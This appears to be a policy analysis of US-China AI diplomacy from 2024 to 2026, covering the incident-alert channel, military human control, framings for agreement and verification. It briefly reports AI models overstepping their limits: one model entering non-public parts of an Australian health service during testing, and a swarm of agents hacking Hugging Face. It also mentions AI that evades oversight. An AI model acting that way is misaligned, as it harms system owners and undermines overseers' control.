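While the two countries' leaders were agreeing on general statements, the people who test AI in each country had little regular contact with each other. In November 2024 the American government hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Its members were the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke criticise the decision to leave out Chinese institutions because they think it weakened the prospects for cooperation.

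China had no national institute when the network formed, which gave the organisers a practical reason to leave it out. That reason weakened in February 2025, when Chinese scientists and policy specialists, with government support, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside the Paris summit. The association, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, offered to cooperate on preventing "substantial AI risks". The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now calls itself a network for measurement and evaluation.

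In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The department said the academy had developed AI models and chips for defence purposes, and the academy said the decision had no factual basis. A year earlier the academy had co-hosted a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists, including two Turing Award winners, agreed on "red lines" for AI, one of which was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

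The listing requires American companies to get a licence before sending the academy controlled goods, software or technology, but it does not forbid conversation or cover published research. An American laboratory could still send someone to a conference there, but its lawyers would probably want to know what the person planned to say, and many organisations would find it simpler to stay away.

The two exclusions probably did less harm than the end of the government dialogue, but they harmed the area where the governments now hope to cooperate. To compare methods for testing models, each side will need people who know how the other works, and these people have had few official chances to meet.

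### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments spent much of 2025 fighting over tariffs and rare earths. They agreed on a truce when Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. At the meeting, Xi listed AI as an area for cooperation, alongside illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases (Associated Press, 2025).

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the flight home, he said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". China's Foreign Ministry said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

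Both governments described the two countries as major AI powers. Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking", and China's Foreign Ministry called them two major AI powers. This suited Beijing, which wants recognition as an equal, but Bessent qualified it by adding that the Chinese were substantially behind.

The two governments agreed less on the purpose of the talks. Bessent wanted a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University's analysis describes this as a mutually acceptable story about a shared threat, because it moved attention from military rivalry to terrorists and criminals. China's Foreign Ministry spoke more vaguely of AI serving human civilisation and the common welfare. Bessent also said that the United States would put "U.S. values" into its best practices and then "roll those out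 to the world". Beijing would be unlikely to describe the purpose of a dialogue between equals that way.

The agreement eventually led to a meeting. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would discuss the risks of frontier models before Xi's visit to Washington.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

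Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held these talks in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade, despite its headline, and mentions AI only in its last sentence. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

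The two leaders adopted the idea that week. Apart from using different names for the technology, their announcements differ only on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". Both governments wrote of establishing a dialogue, although they had already held talks in Geneva. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh on the Chinese list.

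Afterwards Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang, like Bessent with his concern about non-state actors, was describing a danger from people who misuse AI. This framing allows governments and companies to avoid discussing whether their own systems are safe.

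The two sides then disagreed in public about how far the dialogue should go. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). A month later Wang told two American visitors that the countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Bessent's remark about rolling out American practices suggests that Washington also wants other countries to follow a set of practices, so the dispute is partly about who would write them.

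### Who answers, and when

The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete agreement on AI, but they have published very little about how it will work.

| | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | In September, an incident that could threaten national security; in November, a serious incident involving a country's own models | An "AI incident", with no definition |
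| Who staffs the channel | Not stated | Not stated |
| What happens after an alert | Not stated | Not stated |

Bessent's two descriptions of a trigger would cover different events. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that holds health statistics. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the event might have counted as a serious incident involving an American model but not as a threat to national security. The two governments might have disagreed on whether it was one.

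Open-weight models raise another difficulty. If criminals in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack American hospitals, it would be unclear which country the model and the incident belonged to, and Beijing might not know about the attack until Washington told it.

Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, as summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the channel needs named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He argues that it depends only on admitting that both countries are vulnerable, not on trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out that private companies are not part of the channel.

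Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have worked poorly. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In both cases Beijing was angry and showed it by staying silent. An AI alert would more often come from the side at fault, which has a different reason to stay silent because it would be admitting a failure to a rival.

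### The exchange on testing

On 10 November Bessent said the United States also expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command. EconoTimes noted a week later that China's public summary listed neither subject. Wang and Xi have both spoken of preventing risks, which could include testing, but no Chinese official is on record as promising this exchange.

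The two governments could begin with the limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. For instance, each side could explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous to release. American and Chinese testers have measured different things under similar names, so even comparing definitions would be useful.

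### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements.

| Date | Whose words | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent | "This technology" |
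| 19 November 2026 | Xi, as Xinhua reports him | AI, "always" |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent | "Any military decisions", then "major military actions" |

The Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the point as Xi's own, not as an agreement between the leaders. This does not contradict Bessent's account, since a general rule that humans control AI would cover military decisions too. But both governments published the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, and a promise that only one side has published is easier to abandon.

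Bessent's wording also varied within one interview. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and later that no "major military operation" should start without one. Armed forces already use automated systems to shoot down incoming missiles because people react too slowly. A rule about any decision would affect those systems, while a rule about major operations would probably change nothing. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and China has proposed at the UN to ban only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, defined partly by the condition that nobody can stop them once they start. Neither side has explained how the commitment would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep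 humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this claim has even less support. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account or in Reuters' report of Bessent's interview, and Bessent would have had strong reason to mention such an agreement.

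It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a date. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have counted as that round. Officials may also have met without publicity. But neither Xinhua's account nor Reuters' report mentions a separate round, and neither government appears to have announced one since. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

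### Trade, accidents and words

Framing may have had little to do with the steps taken in 2026. Those steps came during a trade truce and in a year of alarming AI incidents, either of which could explain them on its own.

The timing and setting of the dialogue strongly support trade as the explanation for it. The dialogue lapsed during the tariff war and returned once the truce had held for some months. Trade negotiators run it, and China's Commerce Ministry placed the September talks inside the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The September package included tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, a two-month extension of the truce and Chinese purchases of American coal, as Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. Two leaders who want a summit to look successful need things to announce,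 and a dialogue requires almost nothing of them.

But trade does not explain why they chose this announcement, and there is little sign that either side made a concession to get it. Washington's approval of Nvidia H200 chip sales to about ten Chinese companies, which Reuters reported during the May summit, could be seen as one, but Chinese companies placed few orders, as Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting. Washington had also tightened its chip rules just before that meeting, and Xi still used the meeting to call for more coordination on AI.

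Incidents better explain what the two governments have discussed. Shortly before the May summit, Bessent had spoken of "a step change in the power of one large language model", and the agreement that followed was about keeping powerful models away from criminals. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. Two months later, Washington proposed an alert system, which does not appear in Bessent's reported remarks from May. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody has published evidence of what the negotiators had in mind, and officials had agreed before the hack to hold talks.

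The two governments' explanations for the talks are less useful because each favors its own side. Bessent says Beijing wants to talk because the United States is ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators say Washington asked for talks because it fears losing its lead.

The closest matches in wording have not led to the most action, which suggests that shared wording is not the main cause of cooperation. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons was nearly identical in both governments' accounts but had no public follow-up. In September 2026 the governments could not agree on what to call the technology, yet they promised a channel. The comparison is rough, because a new American president took office two months after the nuclear statement, and nobody outside the two governments knows yet whether the channel is working.

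The wording seems to have affected what each government could accept in public. The terms "non-state actors" and "misuse" let both sides discuss danger without accusing each other, which was useful in a month when American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Calling the talks a dialogue let Kratsios insist that they were not governance. This wording made an agreement easier to defend, but there is no sign that it made the leaders want one.

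The truce now runs until January, and the tariff deal remains unfinished, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). If the truce breaks down and officials keep meeting about AI, the trade explanation for those meetings will look much weaker. If the AI talks stop instead, as they did in 2025, it will be hard to argue that shared concern about accidents was sustaining them.

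## Which framings could support an agreement on AI risks

Officials who want an agreement on AI need a framing they can defend at home and the other government can accept. The most likely candidates are human control over the use of force, accidents and incidents, misuse by criminals and terrorists, each country's own security, shared testing science, and loss of control over advanced systems. Four questions help compare them: whether both governments have already used the framing, who in each country would oppose it, what action it would support that the other side could check, and how one side could turn it to its advantage.

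| Framing | Official use so far | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over force | Both, for nuclear weapons; only Washington has announced anything wider | Written military rules, but hardly any weapon in use |
| Accidents and incidents | Both, in September 2026 | Whether alerts arrive, and how soon |
| Criminals and terrorists | Both, in officials' remarks after summits | Accounts closed, suspects arrested |
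| Own security | Both, in domestic rules and plans | Published rules and test results |
| Shared testing science | Washington expects an exchange; Beijing has not confirmed it | Results of the same test on the same open-weight model |
| Loss of control | Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions it; Xi often repeats it | Computing power used for training, if inspectors could visit data centres |

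### Human control over the use of force

Officials can promise human control over weapons and still compete on AI. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that American laboratories must keep their lead, Reuters reported. Because the principle is compatible with the race narrative, few people oppose it as long as it stays general.

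An agreement would face opposition as soon as the two governments named particular weapons. Commanders want machines that react faster than people, and in early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic partly because the company would not let its models run fully autonomous weapons. China's military has its own plans for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare.

Checking whether a country keeps humans in control of its weapons would be very hard. A drone with a human operator can look exactly like one without, and a software update can make it autonomous overnight. Officers could exchange their written rules and explain how they would apply them, which would help somewhat but prove little about what happens in battle. A government could also comply in form only by having someone approve, within seconds, every target the machine suggests.

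### Accidents and incidents

Preventing accidents is the easiest framing to defend in both capitals, because each side gains if the other has fewer of them. It still needs a limit, since US officials don't want to hear about every faulty chatbot. Castro (2025) suggests a workable one in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*. He argues that a self-driving car that crashes in Shenzhen is China's problem, whereas a model that makes it easy to automate cyberattacks or design a biological weapon endangers people everywhere. Castro works for an American think tank and published the article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, so Chinese state media were at least willing to print the distinction.

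The most likely opponents are the people who would have to report failures. If an American laboratory reported a failure to its own government, the information would pass to Beijing, and customers and courts might also learn of it. Chinese officials have punished people for reporting bad news often enough that subordinates hide it, as they hid the number of SARS cases in Beijing in 2003.

A communication channel is easier to check than most promises because each side can see whether messages arrive and get answered. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The American and Soviet operators of the Cold War hotline had such a habit, sending each other test messages every hour. Such tests can show that a line works, but not that a government would admit a real failure.

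The main way to abuse the channel would be to use a report against the country that sent it. If Beijing reported an accident with a Chinese model, American officials could cite it to keep the model out of government contracts. Beijing could likewise quote an American report when it warns other countries against relying on American AI. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 through a confidential NASA-run system that gives American pilots limited protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. The two governments could promise not to use reports in trade or procurement decisions. That promise would be hard to enforce, though a public breach would be visible.

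### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

The United States and China have cooperated successfully against criminals before. In Shenzhen, Xi said that joint efforts against drugs and online fraud had "yielded positive results", according to Xinhua. The same police and customs officials could warn each other about people who use AI for fraud or cyberattacks, and each side could see whether the other closed an account or made an arrest.

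The two governments would have difficulty agreeing on who counts as a criminal. Beijing has long described some Uyghur activists as terrorists, and in 2020 Washington removed the group Beijing most often blames from one of its terrorist lists. A Chinese request to identify someone who asked a chatbot how to organise a protest might take the same form as a request about a bomb. American civil liberties groups would rightly object to any scheme that did not exclude requests about political protest.

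Governments could also use the framing to hide their own conduct. Some Chinese hacking companies work both for state agencies and for themselves, so Beijing could describe an attack by a contractor as ordinary crime. American officials have used the shared danger to argue for the AI race. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

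Model theft raises the same problem. Siddiqui and colleagues found that documents from both countries call for protecting model weights from theft, and both governments would fear a terrorist group with a stolen frontier model. But each government regards the other as the most likely thief. An American official could not explain in detail how a laboratory guards its weights without helping the people the laboratory most wants to keep out.

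### Each country's own security

Framing AI safety as domestic protection carries the least political risk for officials. A government that tests models because it fears cyberattacks on its own power grid does not need to mention its rival, so critics would struggle to accuse it of making a concession. The main opponents would be the companies that pay for the tests.

The weakness of the national security framing is that officials can use it to justify almost anything, including the chip controls, the trade blacklist and the request that American laboratories keep new models from British testers. It gives each government a reason to act but no reason to tell the other what it has done. Advocates of cooperation who use this framing have to show each government that sharing that information is also in its national interest.

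### Shared testing science

Framing cooperation as testing helps support an agreement because it sounds technical and modest. The Foreign Affairs essay that QOSHE reprinted proposes that the United States and China share how they look for dangers but not what they find. They could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to break a model's safety controls, without revealing which attacks worked.

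The essay's best example is a study in a real laboratory. Researchers could give some people AI help and others only published literature, then compare how quickly and accurately each group carried out a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. The two countries could agree on how to choose these procedures and keep the laboratory safe without revealing how their experts get the most help from a model or how much knowledge a weapon-maker would need. The essay would also allow discussion of content filters and limits on use, but not of safeguards that require access to a model's inner workings.

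Separating methods from findings is harder than the essay suggests. When one side asks how to test for a particular danger, the other learns that someone is worried about it. American intelligence agencies and laboratories would probably oppose detailed exchanges for that reason, and Chinese laboratories could fear that results would end up in an American report about unsafe Chinese models. Starting with open-weight models would reduce both problems.

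### Loss of control over advanced systems

Loss of control over AI would harm both countries, so it gives each government the strongest reason to limit its own companies. The other framings mostly let a government blame someone else or require little of it.

The side pressing this framing has also changed. In the documents from 2021 to 2024 that Siddiqui and colleagues compared, Americans wrote far more than Chinese authors about AI that copies itself or evades oversight. By September 2026, Xi was urging the safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Some American scientists and members of Congress agree with Xi on this point but would find it awkward to say so.

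American laboratories and the White House would be the strongest opponents of limits, and Chinese companies that want to build AGI would have similar objections. A cap on model size would favour the country that is behind, but the leading country could also exploit one by setting it just above its own best model and keeping everyone else below it.

If a government promised not to train a model above a certain amount of computing power, someone would have to check that it kept the promise. Inspectors could do this by examining the chips and electricity use in its data centres. No other framing needs inspections this intrusive, and neither government has offered them.

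### What rivals could safely work on together

In an April 2025 study, Bucknall and colleagues, researchers from Britain, the United States, Canada and France, examined which technical work would be safe to share, whatever officials call it. They judged four areas by whether joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

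| Area | Makes AI more capable | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident definitions | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, or ways to confirm claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, or tests of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
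| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification is the next safest because it confirms a claim instead of discovering something new. Bucknall and colleagues note that finding out what data went into a model could reveal a company's secrets, whereas checking whether a named dataset was used gives only a yes or no. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution.

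Verification still has risks. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees the locks and alarms, and an engineer who helps build a verification tool might leave a way to cheat it. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The ratings are expert judgements, and none of the study's authors worked at a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rate the areas differently. The study concentrates on technical danger and did not assess how useful each area would be. Protocols look harmless on that scale, but governments and companies have long used standards to favour their own products. Bessent wants to "roll out" American practices to the world, so Beijing may see more danger in a shared protocol than the table implies.

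The incident channel ranks as one of the safer options because a definition of an AI incident is a protocol. Bucknall and colleagues note that the definition would have to specify who receives what information and how serious an event must be to count. The exchange on testing that Bessent expects is riskier because it involves evaluations. Officials could lower the risk by starting with tests for bias or false answers, which reveal little, although those are not the dangers that prompted the talks.

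### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", a form of cooperation based on each country's own security. The Carnegie Endowment published the proposal in July, two months before the two governments agreed on the incident channel. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. Instead, each government would make its own AI safer because that serves its own interests, whatever the other does.

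Talks would have two purposes. The first is to make both countries better at safety by sharing warnings about new threats and ways to test for them. Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from Chinese regulators, who have several years' experience of registering and testing models. The second is to let each side see what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it takes none and will be more inclined to race.

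Sheehan does not ask the two sides to trust each other. An official who claims to take a danger seriously may be lying, but a specialist who questions that official for several hours can usually tell whether anyone has thought about the problem. This builds confidence that the other side understands the danger, but not that it intends to act on it. In the assurance game, that should raise a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back, though perhaps not by much, since a government may understand a danger and race anyway.

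He sets two conditions. First, safety techniques that also make models more capable should be shared only if the safety gain far outweighs the capability gain. His example is a method that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, though nobody can measure either quantity that precisely. Second, Washington should never trade looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety, because a government that acts only to please another will do the work badly. If Chinese officials want only chips, he would walk away from the talks.

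The proposal is realistic about politics, and the September agreement on the channel fits it well. But a government acting for its own reasons ignores damage to other countries. If a safeguard costs a country 4 and prevents damage worth 5 at home, the country will adopt it without any agreement. If the same safeguard instead prevents damage worth 3 at home and 3 in the other country, neither government will adopt it alone, because it would pay 4 to save 3. If both adopted it, each would avoid damage worth 6 at a cost of 4, a gain of 2. But each could then gain 1 more by quietly dropping its own safeguard, which would save 4 and lose only 3.

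Parallel action should be enough for dangers that fall mainly on the country that causes them, but too weak for dangers that cross borders. The worst AI risks probably cross borders. They may also be bad enough at home to justify almost any safeguard, which would make this weakness matter less. Sheehan acknowledges that the approach might prove insufficient and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

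### Those who want verified limits

People who expect an AI catastrophe think gradual increases in caution are much too slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everybody. They want an international ban on building it, with monitoring of large collections of advanced chips. If they are right, the United States and China would only slightly delay the disaster by each becoming somewhat more careful.

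Brundage and Werner take a more moderate position. They want the United States to keep competing while it negotiates commitments that each side can verify, probably by tracking computing power. Their model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could verify compliance with a treaty. They also recommend steps the United States could take alone, such as paying to fix flaws in widely used open-source software. This is partly intended to benefit China too, which would show that the United States was not preparing for an AI war.

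The case for verification is strongest where a country gains by cheating, as with the safeguard that costs 4 and saves 3 at home. The practical obstacle is that methods for checking how someone uses chips are at an early stage, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who think inspectors would need protection against physical tampering and a second method, such as spot checks of chip shipments. Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power that is strict today might be loose in two years.

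This disagreement is partly about timing. Verification research is one of the safer kinds of joint work, and under Sheehan's approach the two countries could begin it before agreeing to any limit. The United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment before they agreed on the protocols that let them ratify their treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. If advanced AI is only a year or two away, though, there may be no time to do the research first, and advocates of immediate limits have a point that supporters of a gradual approach cannot answer.

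### Those who think talking helps Beijing

Other critics object to talks of any kind. Their argument has a long history in Congress, from the Cox committee to the members who wanted to let the science agreement lapse. In September 2024, House Republicans published a report arguing that joint research paid for by American taxpayers had helped China's military. On AI, these critics argue that Americans know more about frontier safety and would therefore teach more than they learned. They also argue that Beijing would gain recognition as an equal, could use the talks as a reason for Washington to delay new chip controls, and could send officials to every meeting without changing anything it does.

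The objection is partly plausible. In Geneva the Chinese side did want to talk about chips, and a dialogue that leaders treat as an achievement is hard to cancel. The objection is strong against joint tests for cyberattacks, because the methods are valuable, but weak against an incident channel, where American officials would mainly gain by hearing about a Chinese accident sooner. It also depends on an American lead in safety, and Sheehan doubts that this lead is permanent.

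The best protection is to decide in advance what would count as failure. The critics would have been right about this dialogue if, after a year, China had sent only diplomats, answered no technical questions and raised chips at every session. A narrow agenda would make such a failure easier to see. The Foreign Affairs essay also suggests using Chinese experts close to the government, such as those at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, and asking Britain to help when relations are bad. Either step would make the talks less likely to turn into another argument about trade.

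### What the public would support

Politicians who fear being called soft on China might worry less if voters liked the idea of an agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) offers some encouragement from a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged invented policies whose features varied at random so that researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing and stronger for military AI, which is a good sign for framing an agreement around human control over force.

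The same study found that political ideology did not affect support for regulation, but seeing AI as a high risk did. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews research in which support tended to rise when people learned about specific risks, such as discrimination by automated decisions or misuse in surveillance. A politician would therefore probably win more support by describing a hospital that lost its computers than by warning about "AI risk".

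Framing AI as a race can make an agreement harder to reach. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups might do so. Yet people do not necessarily see rivalry and cooperation as opposites. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, respondents on average weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

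These studies are weak evidence about which framings could support an agreement. Horowitz studied weapons, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* tested features of rules without describing them as part of a race or a partnership. The word "international" may also have made respondents think of allies. None of the studies estimates the effect of describing the same US-China agreement in different ways.

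A survey in the United States could test fairly cheaply how framing affects public support for the incident channel. Researchers could describe the channel to one group as protection from accidents, to another as cooperation with China and to a third as a way to stay ahead safely, then ask each group whether it approved. They would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. A similar survey in China would be harder to run and interpret, because respondents might hesitate to criticise a policy that Xi had endorsed. Public opinion also matters less there, and even in the United States very few people will base their vote on an incident channel.

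### Agreeing on a word

Diplomats often choose a word because each side can read it in its own way. Henry Kissinger called this "constructive ambiguity", and the relationship between the United States and China depends on an example of it. In their 1979 agreement to establish diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used *chengren* (承认), which usually means "recognise" and sounds much more like consent. American officials said only the English text bound them. The two governments have argued about Taiwan ever since, but the ambiguity let them open embassies and trade.

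Vague wording worked much worse in Singapore in June 2018, when Trump and Kim Jong Un agreed to work towards "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". The Americans meant that North Korea would give up its weapons, but North Korea had long used the phrase to include an end to the American nuclear threat against it. The two sides could not agree on who should do what first, and their next summit, in Hanoi, collapsed eight months later.

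An ambiguous word is useful in a title, a preamble or a statement of purpose, but dangerous wherever someone must act on it or decide whether the other side has broken a promise. The United States and China could run embassies for decades without settling what "acknowledges" meant, whereas North Korea and the United States had to agree on what "denuclearization" included before anything could be dismantled.

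The United States and China can use different names for their dialogue, such as "super intelligence" and "AI". "Human control" works as a principle, but it would not work as a rule about which weapons may fire on their own. A speech can use the Chinese word *anquan* to mean both safety and security, but a list of joint projects has to specify which is meant.

"Guardrails" has so far been the least defined of these words. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, Trump said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Xi called for safeguards at the White House that day. In November Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance reported. Trump could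 take both positions because the word committed him to nothing specific. This vagueness may have helped him move towards Xi's position without admitting it, and it will have been useful if officials now define the word.

"Incident" is the word that most needs a definition, because an official may have to apply it at short notice. Before negotiating one, each government could go through the same list of 20 real and invented events and mark those it would expect the other to report. The list might include the swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, the model that entered an Australian health service, and a gang's attack on American hospitals with a downloaded Chinese model. The matching answers would give the governments a working definition, whatever each called the technology, and the differences would show officials which events the other side might not report.
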